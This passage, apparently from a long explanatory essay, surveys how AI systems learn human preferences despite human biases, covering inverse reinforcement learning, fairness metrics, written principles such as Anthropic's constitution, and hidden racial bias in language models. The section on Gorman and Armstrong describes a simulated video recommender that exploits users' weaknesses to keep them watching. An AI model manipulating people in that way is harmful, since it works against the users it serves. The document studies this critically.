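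A sensible explanation is probably much longer because it has to specify the person's errors in detail. One known error is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. A full description of her planner would have to include how strongly anchoring affects her and why it seems to affect her more when she buys chocolate than when she buys wine.

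This part of the argument is not a proof, because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal reasons for thinking that sensible explanations are complex. The reversed explanation is harder to rule out. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes two minus signs, one on the goals and one on the planner, so the two are almost equally simple, and Occam's razor cannot be used to decide even whether the driver wants pedestrians to get across.

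Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or what counts as acting sensibly. Observation alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People work out one another's wishes every day and often agree. Hardly anyone, for example, would take the reversed explanation of the driver seriously. This agreement suggests that people share many normative assumptions.

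Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a hand that almost certainly wins. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step of it meant.

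### Writing the errors into the model

Telling a prejudiced driver from an inattentive one is harder than ruling out absurd explanations. One approach is to describe likely errors in advance and have the program weigh them against differences in goals as explanations for the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and for temptation, which it represented as giving too much weight to near-term rewards.

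In one of their examples, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two walks and at a vegetarian café on a third. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, which is only slightly better than even and depends on how much random error the researchers assumed beforehand.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. When someone who usually ate at the café set off towards it but ended up in the doughnut shop, participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. The model's assumptions therefore resemble the ones people make about each other.

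The walker's route was revealing because she had headed for the café first. Records of whether drivers gave way contain no such clue. From them, the program could calculate only the share of pedestrians drivers stopped for, which is the share they noticed multiplied by the share of those they stopped for. Its estimate of each factor would depend mainly on the engineers' initial assumptions. Records of late, hard braking might help, since they would suggest that drivers wanted to stop for people they had almost failed to notice.

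*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested whether richer records can reveal lapses of attention. Its simulated drivers plan as though only some of the objects on the road exist. In one test, a driver who tended to ignore ice crossed each of two icy patches about equally often. A standard IRL model could fit this behaviour only by adding a reward for driving on ice or by making the driver more erratic or short-sighted. The fitted model mostly crossed the first patch, avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach its destination. Inattention can therefore produce behaviour that a difference in goals does not reproduce.

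In traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the method recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But Banerjee and colleagues gave the program the drivers' goals, so it only had to infer what they overlooked. Anyone looking for prejudice needs to infer the goals as well. The method also had trouble inferring biases about parked cars in a simpler simulation, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to them anyway. The same might be true of pedestrians.

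### Learning the errors from data

Engineers who build human errors into a model have to know which errors people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that accounted only for short-sightedness might infer that he enjoys writing through the night.

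Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing by training a neural network to act as the planner, errors included. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they tried two different ones. In one version, they gave the program the person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it learned her errors from those and used them to infer her goals in the rest. In the other, they gave it none of her goals. It started from the assumption that she planned perfectly, then adjusted the planner to fit her behaviour.

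They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids, some of them overconfident, overcautious or easily tempted. Acting on the goals the program inferred earned 85% to 90% of the maximum reward on average. Assuming noisy rationality earned 80%, and assuming perfect rationality earned 67%. Without the starting assumption of good planning, the second version earned about zero, which is what acting on randomly chosen goals might earn.

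However, the learned planners were less accurate than an exact formula. When the simulated person made no errors, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the planner for the time being, though better networks could reduce it.

Neither assumption suits prejudice very well. Engineers could learn how drivers overlook things from tasks where the drivers' goals are obvious, such as avoiding bollards. But Shah and colleagues' method requires people to make the same errors in these tasks as in those where their goals are unknown, and drivers who overlook one group of pedestrians more than another may not overlook bollards in a comparable way. Starting from the assumption that drivers plan well is also risky, since it favours the conclusion that they drove past B because they wanted to.

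If engineers know what errors someone makes, those errors can help them infer what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and reveals her preference by heading for the reward she likes better.

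### Learning from several imperfect people

Another possibility is to compare people who make different mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out that probabilistic methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best choice. Their alternative keeps every reward function under which each person falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. Each additional person can rule out some of the remaining reward functions, and under certain conditions the method can find the right ones even if nobody in the data behaves ideally.

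In a simplified version of the giving-way example, let *x* be the value of giving way to someone from B, and let driving on be worth 0. A driver who gives way to B 45% of the time falls short of the best result by 0.55*x* if *x* is positive and by 0.45|*x*| if it is negative. If engineers assume she never falls short by more than 0.2, *x* can be anything from −0.44 to 0.36, so they can't tell from her record whether giving way to B is good or bad.

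If the engineers add a driver who gives way to B 90% of the time and state that she is within 0.05 of the best, the range narrows to between −0.06 and 0.36. This rules out nearly every reward function that counts against giving way to B, but only because the engineers declared her almost ideal. If they had instead placed the same trust in a driver who gave way to B 10% of the time, they would have ruled out most of the reward functions that favour giving way. The method makes the normative assumption explicit as a number for each driver, but someone still has to choose those numbers.

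### Impulses and considered choices

Many people would trust a driver's considered choices over her impulses. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, turned that idea into a model with two reward functions. A fast, automatic system proposes an action, and a slow, deliberate system can overrule it at a cost. The person picks the action with the highest value of

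*r*₂(*a*) − ψ × [*r*₁(*a*\*) − *r*₁(*a*)]

where *r*₁ holds the fast system's rewards, *r*₂ holds the slow system's rewards, *a*\* is the action the fast system likes best, and ψ (psi) is the difficulty of resisting it.

In Peysakhovich's example, the fast system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the slow system values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. Choosing the smoothie scores 1 − ψ and choosing the doughnut scores −1, so the person eats the doughnut whenever ψ is above 2. In a simulation, standard IRL inferred that she liked doughnuts, because she ate one whenever she started close to it. An assistant relying on that inference would offer her a doughnut when she would have been better off with nothing. The two-system model correctly inferred that only the fast system valued doughnuts, but it could also produce errors if the researcher was mistaken about whether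 the fast system anticipates being overruled.

The same model could describe a driver who feels an impulse to drive past B but sincerely wants to treat everyone alike. Evidence for this might come from choices she makes in advance, such as supporting a camera that fines drivers who don't stop. However, Peysakhovich openly says that his model assumes, without establishing, that the slow system's goals are her real ones.

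*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that most software trained on human behaviour faces a similar difficulty. Its makers want to know what a person likes or what an expert knows, but they train it to predict what people do. One of the paper's examples is an imagined "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. She had been limiting herself to a few small bags of Doritos, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses will also learn the mistakes they make when tired. Some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start.

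Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking on an article, with slower ones, such as reading it to the end. Where the two differ, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what the person wants. They also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learning how their answers differ from their behaviour, and applying the correction to everyone else. Agan and colleagues found that the ranking in Facebook's News Feed favoured users' own racial groups. Making this correction there would mean recording the race of the people who post.

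These remedies require more precise psychology than now exists. Suppose people favour their own group by six percentage points when they have one second to choose and by four when they have two. The bias will vanish at four seconds if it falls by two points with every extra second, but it will never quite vanish if it falls by a third each time. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating beyond the data requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, and that psychologists have built few of these.

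### Discounting suspect answers

Chatbot developers face the problem whenever they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards. The program usually uses the same exponential rule as IRL, with one fixed β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β for the suspect choices so that they count for less.

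They tested this on questions about well-known reasoning errors, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β answered correctly only about 1.7% of the time on the larger set of questions. With the adjustment, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training. The results depended on how well the judging model recognised the error. Answers improved by over 80 percentage points where it was more than 85% accurate, but hardly improved where it did little better than chance.

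Horter and colleagues left out the questions about stereotyping, which they considered a social bias rather than a cognitive one. Those questions would have been the most relevant to social judgment, but also a harder test of the principle. Errors of logic can be checked against a correct answer, whereas a model that gives less weight to prejudiced choices needs a standard for deciding which choices are prejudiced, and the people who made those choices may dispute that standard. Horter and colleagues themselves worry about paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences.

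### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

A program that separates people's goals from their errors describes both. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that somebody could use the description of errors to exploit people. They simulated a video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Some features of a video match what the user enjoys, while others, such as cliffhangers, only make it harder to stop watching.

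A system that knew both her tastes and her weaknesses and tried to maximise the chance of her finishing the video succeeded 77% of the time. Her average score was −2.4, worse than if she had done something else. A system that always chose the video she would most enjoy got her to finish only 46% of the time, but her score was about +3. A system that started out knowing only her tastes did less harm at first than one that started out knowing her weaknesses, but it became more harmful as it learned what else kept her watching.

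The simulation shows how such harm could arise, but not how large it would be in practice, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas that determine what users watch and enjoy. The harm also depended on giving the system a goal that differed from the user's. Still, a company that had measured how much more readily its customers trust their own racial group could use that measurement either to correct its rankings or to choose which salesperson's face to show them. In a short post about the work, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) recommends that systems learn from preferences already labelled as such. This would reduce the danger, but would require someone to label the preferences first.

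### When people stand by their prejudice

Gorman and Armstrong give a person's wish to "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me" as an example of a normative assumption. If someone has that wish, a system has her authority to correct her behaviour. The methods that look for errors or considered choices work best for people like her.

These methods have nothing to correct in a driver who sees pedestrians from B perfectly well, has thought about it for years and still believes they should wait. Becker called this a taste for discrimination. Eye tracking would show that he noticed them, a survey would confirm his view, and under the two-system model his impulses and considered goals would agree. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. By that definition his prejudice is a preference, and a more accurate method will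 report it more faithfully.

Such drivers could also produce the figures in the original example. If three-quarters of drivers give way to both groups 60% of the time, and the rest give way to A 60% of the time but never to B, the overall rates are again 60% for A and 45% for B. With enough records of each driver, an IRL program could identify the hostile quarter and estimate the other drivers' goals separately. The engineers would still have to decide whether the hostile drivers' goal should affect how the car treats people at all. If they exclude it, they do so on moral grounds, not because the program inferred it wrongly.

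## Stating how people ought to be judged

Normative specification means telling an AI system how to treat people instead of having it learn this from human behavior. For example, an engineer might decide that some drivers' hostility to one group of pedestrians should have no effect on a car that learns from human drivers. Some philosophers think normative specification is unavoidable, because no amount of data about how people judge one another can show how they ought to. Whether it works depends on who writes the norm and how faithfully the trained system follows it.

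### From what people value to what is right

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways of giving a machine values. In "mimetic" alignment, the machine imitates what people do, prefer or say. In "anchored" alignment, its designers tie its behaviour to things that matter in their own right, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except where moral philosophers recognise exceptions.

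One argument against mimetic alignment is that the evidence it uses, such as surveys, clicks and recordings, only describes what people do or think. As Hume argued, descriptions alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do, and philosophers call the attempt to make them do so the naturalistic fallacy. If most landlords in a town turn away applicants with foreign names, for example, it doesn't follow that a letting agency's software should do the same.

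The argument about landlords would be valid if it had another premise, that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to hold all the values they observe in others, so they can hardly want machines to hold them. In a fuller version of their argument, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), they add that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism.

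A developer could keep bad behaviour out of the training data instead. Kim and colleagues think this is reasonable, but the standard then comes from the developer's principles for choosing the data, which the developer ought to state and defend. They give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did so. If it had watched people on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle.

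They also discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Researchers used the answers to infer how much people value saving, for instance, a young person rather than an old one. If a culture valued members of a minority less, a car built on its answers would be less likely to save them. The website's scenarios avoided that result by leaving out race and ethnicity. But leaving them out was an ethical choice, and it made the answers a less accurate picture of the culture without testing whether the remaining preferences were ethical.

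The argument is sound, but it does not rule out narrower premises than the one Kim and colleagues reject. Someone might hold that machines should follow the values people would keep after careful thought, or that experienced drivers are good judges of when to stop. These norms would still need defending, as do the normative assumptions that IRL requires. The argument also concerns what would justify a machine's behaviour, not whether the behaviour is good.

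Facts about people's opinions still have a role in Kim and colleagues' own proposal, which they call hybrid alignment. Ethics supplies a test, and observation shows whether an action passes it. One of their tests asks whether a person could act on her reasons if everyone with the same reasons did likewise:

◇ₐ P( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

*C* stands for the reasons and *A* for the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means that the person *a* can rationally believe what follows. A shoplifter takes a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would lock their watches up and she could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Predicting how shops would react requires observation, perhaps by asking shopkeepers. The other two tests require actions to produce at least as much welfare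 as any permissible alternative, and not to interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

It is less clear that the first test would rule out a guard's prejudiced conduct. Even if every guard followed customers from group B because that group steals slightly more often, the practice would not undermine any guard's reason for doing it. An objection would have to rest on the harm the guard causes, his interference with what the customers are trying to do, or a separate rule about equal treatment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that passing their three tests may not be enough to make an action right.

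### Preferences that should not count

Utilitarians already have a norm, which is to satisfy people's preferences as well as possible overall, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian engineer might therefore think it right to give hostile drivers' goals the same weight as anyone else's.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams that makes this hard to accept. A prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and someone proposes removing the minority. Suppose a million people would each gain one unit of satisfaction and 1,000 people would each lose 500. The gains would total 1,000,000 and the losses 500,000, so removal would increase total satisfaction.

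The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies because real bigots' desires are never strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires needn't be strong if the majority is large enough. He also points to more ordinary decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration, in which satisfying people's prejudices could decide the outcome if the other considerations are closely balanced.

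In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi tried to solve the problem from within utilitarianism. He first separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from the "true" preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were calm enough to choose well. In his view, only true preferences should count. This step deals with the driver who overlooks pedestrians from B or hurries past them on impulse, and it resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' appeal to deliberate choice.

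In his second step, Harsanyi deals with the driver who has thought about it for years and still wants B to wait. Harsanyi argues that even true preferences should not count if they are clearly antisocial, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi writes that the hostile driver remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so the driver's wish to get home on time would still count.

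In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) argues for a similar remedy. Many critics of utilitarianism respond to ugly preferences by giving potential victims rights that no sum of preferences can override. Goodin thinks this is premature, because one can first ask what lies behind a preference and whether it can be cleaned up. Chang describes Goodin's proposal as a set of "input filters", which keep certain kinds of desire out of the sum.

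Someone who bears group B no malice may still take more pleasure in the success of people like himself. In Agan and colleagues' film experiment, participants who favoured recommenders from their own group may have felt this way. Harsanyi's list does not cover this preference, but a wider exclusion proposed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin does. Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may want segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Otherwise a person's share would depend partly on how much others respect or like him, and he would not be treated as their equal.

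H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring people's external preferences fails to treat those people as equals. Chang agrees that Dworkin's complaint of "double counting" assumes what it should prove, but he defends the exclusion by arguing that partiality towards some people is incompatible with equal concern for all. Harsanyi later accepted the wider exclusion too. Even so, the exclusion doesn't remove every objectionable result, because the white applicant's personal preference for less competition still counts in favour of segregation.

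Both exclusions also require knowing why someone wants something, which neither driving records nor votes reveal. Dworkin defended rights partly because a democracy cannot sort voters' preferences by motive but can put some decisions out of voters' reach. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the US Supreme Court similarly ruled that a divorced mother's marriage to a man of another race could not be a state's reason for taking her child away. The Court said of private biases that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". A judge can apply this ruling without finding out who is prejudiced. Software developers can likewise restrict what a system does without sorting the motives of the people who supplied its data.

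### Who writes the rule

If the norm does not come from observing people, somebody has to write it, and no one is obviously qualified to. A majority vote does not guarantee a fair norm. Kim and colleagues mention Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Specialists may be no better. One system, GenEth, learned general principles from the intuitions of professional ethicists, but Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's.

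People who write rules have prejudices too. A headteacher who bans a hairstyle as untidy may be banning one that mainly Black pupils wear. But critics can read a written rule, test it on difficult cases and find out who adopted it. They can do much less with the averaged reactions of several hundred anonymous viewers. This advantage is smaller when the bias lies in what the writer left out, since readers tend to check the rules that are there.

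Another objection is that written rules can't capture skills that people can't put into words. A car can't follow a rule to stop for anyone who means to cross unless it can tell who does. One reply is to build a mixed system that learns perception from examples but follows a written rule when deciding what to do. This works well for a rule about people waiting at a marked crossing, but less well when the rule's wording calls for judgment, as in a ban on "threatening" comments. Experiments on labelling also suggest that perception and applying the rule are harder to separate than they look.

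### Equal treatment as an equation

Data scientists often write the norm as an equation that a model's decisions should satisfy. Suppose a lender's model flags applicants who it predicts will default on a loan. Let *A* be the applicant's group, *Y* what she would do (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and *Ŷ* the model's decision (1 if it flags her). Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, use three common definitions of fairness:

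- Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group, so P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*) is the same for both.
- Equalised odds means that it flags the same share of each group's defaulters, and also the same share of each group's reliable payers, so P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y*, *A*) is the same for both groups whether *Y* is 1 or 0.
- Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be right in each group, so P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A*) is the same for both. (Memarrast and colleagues use a stricter version that applies to the people the model doesn't flag as well.)

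All three sound reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy them together. Suppose that 20% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B would default. In both groups, the model catches 60% of defaulters, and 60% of the people it flags would default.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and would default | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 80 | 160 |
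| Total flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Share of reliable payers flagged | 10% | 27% |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to be unreliable whichever group they come from, so the model satisfies predictive parity. But a reliable applicant from B is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one from A, which breaks equalised odds. The model also flags twice as many people from B, which breaks demographic parity.

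The result follows from a formula for the share of reliable payers whom the model flags, or false positive rate:

false positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

Precision is the share of flags that are right. If precision and the detection rate are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate gets the higher false positive rate. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of reliable payers and caught 60% of defaulters in both groups would satisfy equalised odds. But 80% of its flags in B would be right (240 out of 300), against 60% in A, so the lender would be turning people from A away on weaker evidence. A model can satisfy equalised odds and have equal precision only in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes.

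Choosing one of these definitions means taking a side in the dispute over the accurate guard who challenges shoppers from both groups at the same probability of theft. People who think he does nothing wrong will want a flag to rest on equally strong evidence in each group, which is close to predictive parity. Those who, like Bolinger, worry about mistakes repeatedly harming the same people have more reason to want equalised odds. Neither definition exposes label bias. Demographic parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, but it requires the model to flag an equal share of each group even when the groups really differ.

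Developers seldom insist on perfect equality under any definition. They usually measure how far the model falls short and add that to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

error + α₁ × (demographic parity gap) + α₂ × (equalised odds gap) + α₃ × (predictive parity gap)

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ represent how much accuracy the developer would give up to close each gap. Somebody has to choose them, and Memarrast and colleagues warn that debate over the right values could delay or derail a project.

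### Doing better than people on every measure

Memarrast and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing the weights. They start with sets of human decisions and train a model to match or beat as many of the sets as possible on every measure at once. They call a model that does this for 90% of the sets "90% superhuman". The method is a kind of imitation, because it takes the acceptable balance between accuracy and fairness from the human decisions, but the model is supposed to improve on those decisions.

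Training needs a score that shows how close the model is to winning. Memarrast and colleagues use one called subdominance, which they calculate for each measure *k*:

subdominanceₖ = max(0, αₖ × (model's shortfall − people's shortfall) + 1)

A shortfall is an error rate or a fairness gap, so lower is better. Suppose people make mistakes in 30% of cases and αₖ is 10. A model that is wrong 20% of the time scores 10 × (−0.10) + 1, or 0. One that is wrong 25% of the time scores 0.5, and one that is wrong 35% of the time scores 1.5. The score cannot fall below zero, so beating people by more than ten percentage points does not improve it further. This stops the model from making up for a large racial gap with outstanding accuracy. The program adds up the scores for all the measures, averages them over the sets of human decisions and adjusts the model to lower the total, learning the αₖ values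 as it does so.

Memarrast and colleagues used decisions made by existing fairness algorithms, not people, in their experiments. They ran the algorithms on random portions of two datasets to produce 50 sets of decisions for each. One dataset came from a census, where the task was to predict high incomes, and the other from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In some tests, they first reversed 20% of the outcomes and group labels to imitate human error.

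On the census data without added errors, their model beat 96% of the sets of decisions on accuracy and all three fairness measures together, while the best of five other methods beat 42%. On COMPAS, their model beat all 50 sets made without added errors, but so did two simpler methods. Their model was also wrong about 37% of the people and had an equalised odds gap of 12 percentage points. A model can therefore be "100% superhuman" and still treat two groups quite differently if the decisions it is compared with were bad enough.

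The method assumes that the people it learns from mean well but make mistakes. If police officers search innocent people from one group 40 percentage points more often than those from another out of dislike for the first group, a model that reduces the gap to 30 points is fairer than the officers but still badly unfair. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the model will not account for any kind of fairness that is not among its measures. They also say that developers who know what balance they want will get better results by aiming for it directly. Their method is probably most useful to an organisation whose staff already try to be fair but are inconsistent.

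### Asking whether someone broke the rule

Many norms are written in words, and a system has to learn what the words cover. A school's dress code might forbid short skirts, for example. A developer could ask people to label photographs of skirts as short or not short, and program the system to report every short skirt as a violation. Or the developer could show people the dress code and ask whether each outfit breaks it. The two procedures ought to give the same answers, because the code forbids only the features it lists.

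Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people who report whether banned features are present reach different judgments from people who decide whether a rule has been broken. The researchers wrote four short codes, covering clothes in an office or school, meals in schools, dogs in a block of flats and comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features. Dogs, for instance, could not be large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions. In the "descriptive" condition, people reported which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. In the "normative" condition, people read the code, decided whether it had been broken and then gave their reasons. The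 study had 3,373 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk.

People who were judging violations were more lenient than people in the descriptive condition. Their labels amounted to a violation less often, by less than eight percentage points for clothes and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. They were also less likely to report that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. The two procedures differed most on borderline cases. Among meals that people in the descriptive condition often disagreed about, 63% received significantly different labels under the two procedures.

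The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the purpose of the labels, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, without showing them the code. This tested whether the gap arose because only the people judging violations knew that purpose. Asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest that people judging violations give the benefit of the doubt because they see that a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the code, unlike merely misdescribing it as large, may leave its owner without a home.

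Models trained on descriptive labels were harsher than people, wrongly reporting more violations, and were less accurate at predicting people's judgments. Accuracy fell by as much as it would have if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half of the data. On the forum comments, asking labelers the right question improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for switching to a larger model.

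These results are evidence against separating learning the facts from writing the norm. If a system learns from factual labels who looks "aggressive" and a rule then requires security staff to stop aggressive people, they will probably stop people whom the labellers would have let go. Perceptive Automata's viewers also answered factual questions without being told how the car would treat people as a result.

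It is less certain that asking about violations reduces prejudice. The experiment wasn't designed to test that, and two of the codes concerned food and dogs. Giving the benefit of the doubt involves discretion, and people may favor members of their own group. A headteacher could be lenient about most girls' skirts but strict about others'. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, from people representative of those the system will affect, though this would cost much more than reusing existing data. They also say their results undermine the idea of "superhuman" performance in applying norms, because the standard is human judgment.

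That standard is open to the objection that Kim and colleagues raise. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the lenient answers as correct because people gave them, but one could equally say that these people failed to apply a code they had just read. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a judgment and then justify it, and note that juries usually return a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. Either way, the method is a hybrid in which somebody states the norm and labellers show how to apply it.

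### Written principles for language models

Companies that develop chatbots state norms at greater length. After a language model has learned to predict text, much of which contains stereotypes, the company trains it further using feedback from people who compare its answers. The company's instructions to these people are already a norm of sorts.

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles more directly. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and is then trained on the revised answers. A model also compares pairs of answers according to the principles, replacing some human comparisons. The list of principles Anthropic published in 2023 included an instruction to choose the least racist and sexist answer. Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 gives reasons as well as rules, and instructs its Claude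 models not to help businesses discriminate illegally against their own users. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs models to apply the same standards to people in similar situations.

Principles like these are easier to agree with than to apply. Lenders and their critics disagree, for example, about whether two loan applicants are in similar situations if they have the same income but live in neighbourhoods with different default rates. A model that follows the principle has to decide. However, a general principle can apply to cases that nobody listed in advance, while the three fairness equations can be used only after somebody has defined the groups and the outcome.

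Training of this kind changes what models write. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text favoured the group they were writing as and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training did so. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a paper on medical decisions, likewise describes human feedback as effective at suppressing hate speech and overt stereotypes.

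### Open and hidden bias

A model that avoids racist statements may still treat people differently because of their race. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models, including GPT-4, pairs of texts with the same or similar content, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might have, or whether a defendant who had written the text should be convicted.

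The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented cases where the text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of standard English. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the newer ones gave mostly favourable descriptions. Human feedback had improved what the models said openly about Black people but had not similarly improved their reactions to the dialect. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method remains useful because it reveals a prejudice that direct questions do not reveal.

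Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They tested eight models that had been trained to avoid open bias, looking for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one test, adapted from the Implicit Association Test, they gave the model a list of words and asked it to put one of two names or group labels beside each. In another, they asked it to make a decision about two people, such as which should have a clerical job and which should be a supervisor. The models often followed the stereotype, for example by giving the supervisor's job to the candidate with a typically White name.

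This version only partly resembles the human test, because it relies on the model's answers, while the original measures people's speed. Both of Bai and colleagues' tests also made the model choose between two people, which brings out small preferences that might not show if it assessed each person separately. This affects what the results mean in practice, because a lender usually considers one applicant at a time, while an employer with a single vacancy has to compare applicants.

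*Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested the effect of this kind of training more directly, by comparing a model before and after it. The paper measured explicit bias by how often the model agreed with statements linking a race to something negative. It measured implicit bias by having the model pair negative words with "black" or "white", which an unbiased model would choose about equally often. Training reduced explicit bias but raised the share of negative words paired with "black" from 64.1% to 91.4%.

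The proposed explanation is that training made the model less aware of race. "Black" can mean a colour or a group of people, and the trained model behaved as though it meant a colour, so it did not treat the task as one that required care. When the researchers used names associated with each race, which are harder to mistake for colours, the figure fell to 38.5%. By the researchers' standard of 50%, that is, if anything, a moderate bias in the other direction.

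This explanation also makes the most alarming figure, 91.4%, poor evidence about how the model would treat a Black applicant. If the model really took "black" for a colour, it may have paired the word with negative ones as much because of phrases such as "black mood" as because of any belief about Black people. The figure is better evidence that a model may not apply what it has learned about fairness unless it recognises that race is involved. Hofmann and colleagues' results fit this, since a dialect indicates race without naming it.

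The tests show that asking a model for opinions about racial groups does not reveal whether it follows a norm of equal treatment, because training changes those opinions more than it changes the model's other behaviour. A better check would be to give the model pairs of loan or job applications that differ only in a name, a dialect or a postcode. The tests cover particular models, and companies have since changed both their principles and their training, so the results do not show that training on written principles always leaves hidden bias untouched.

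## How pedestrians are detected and given way

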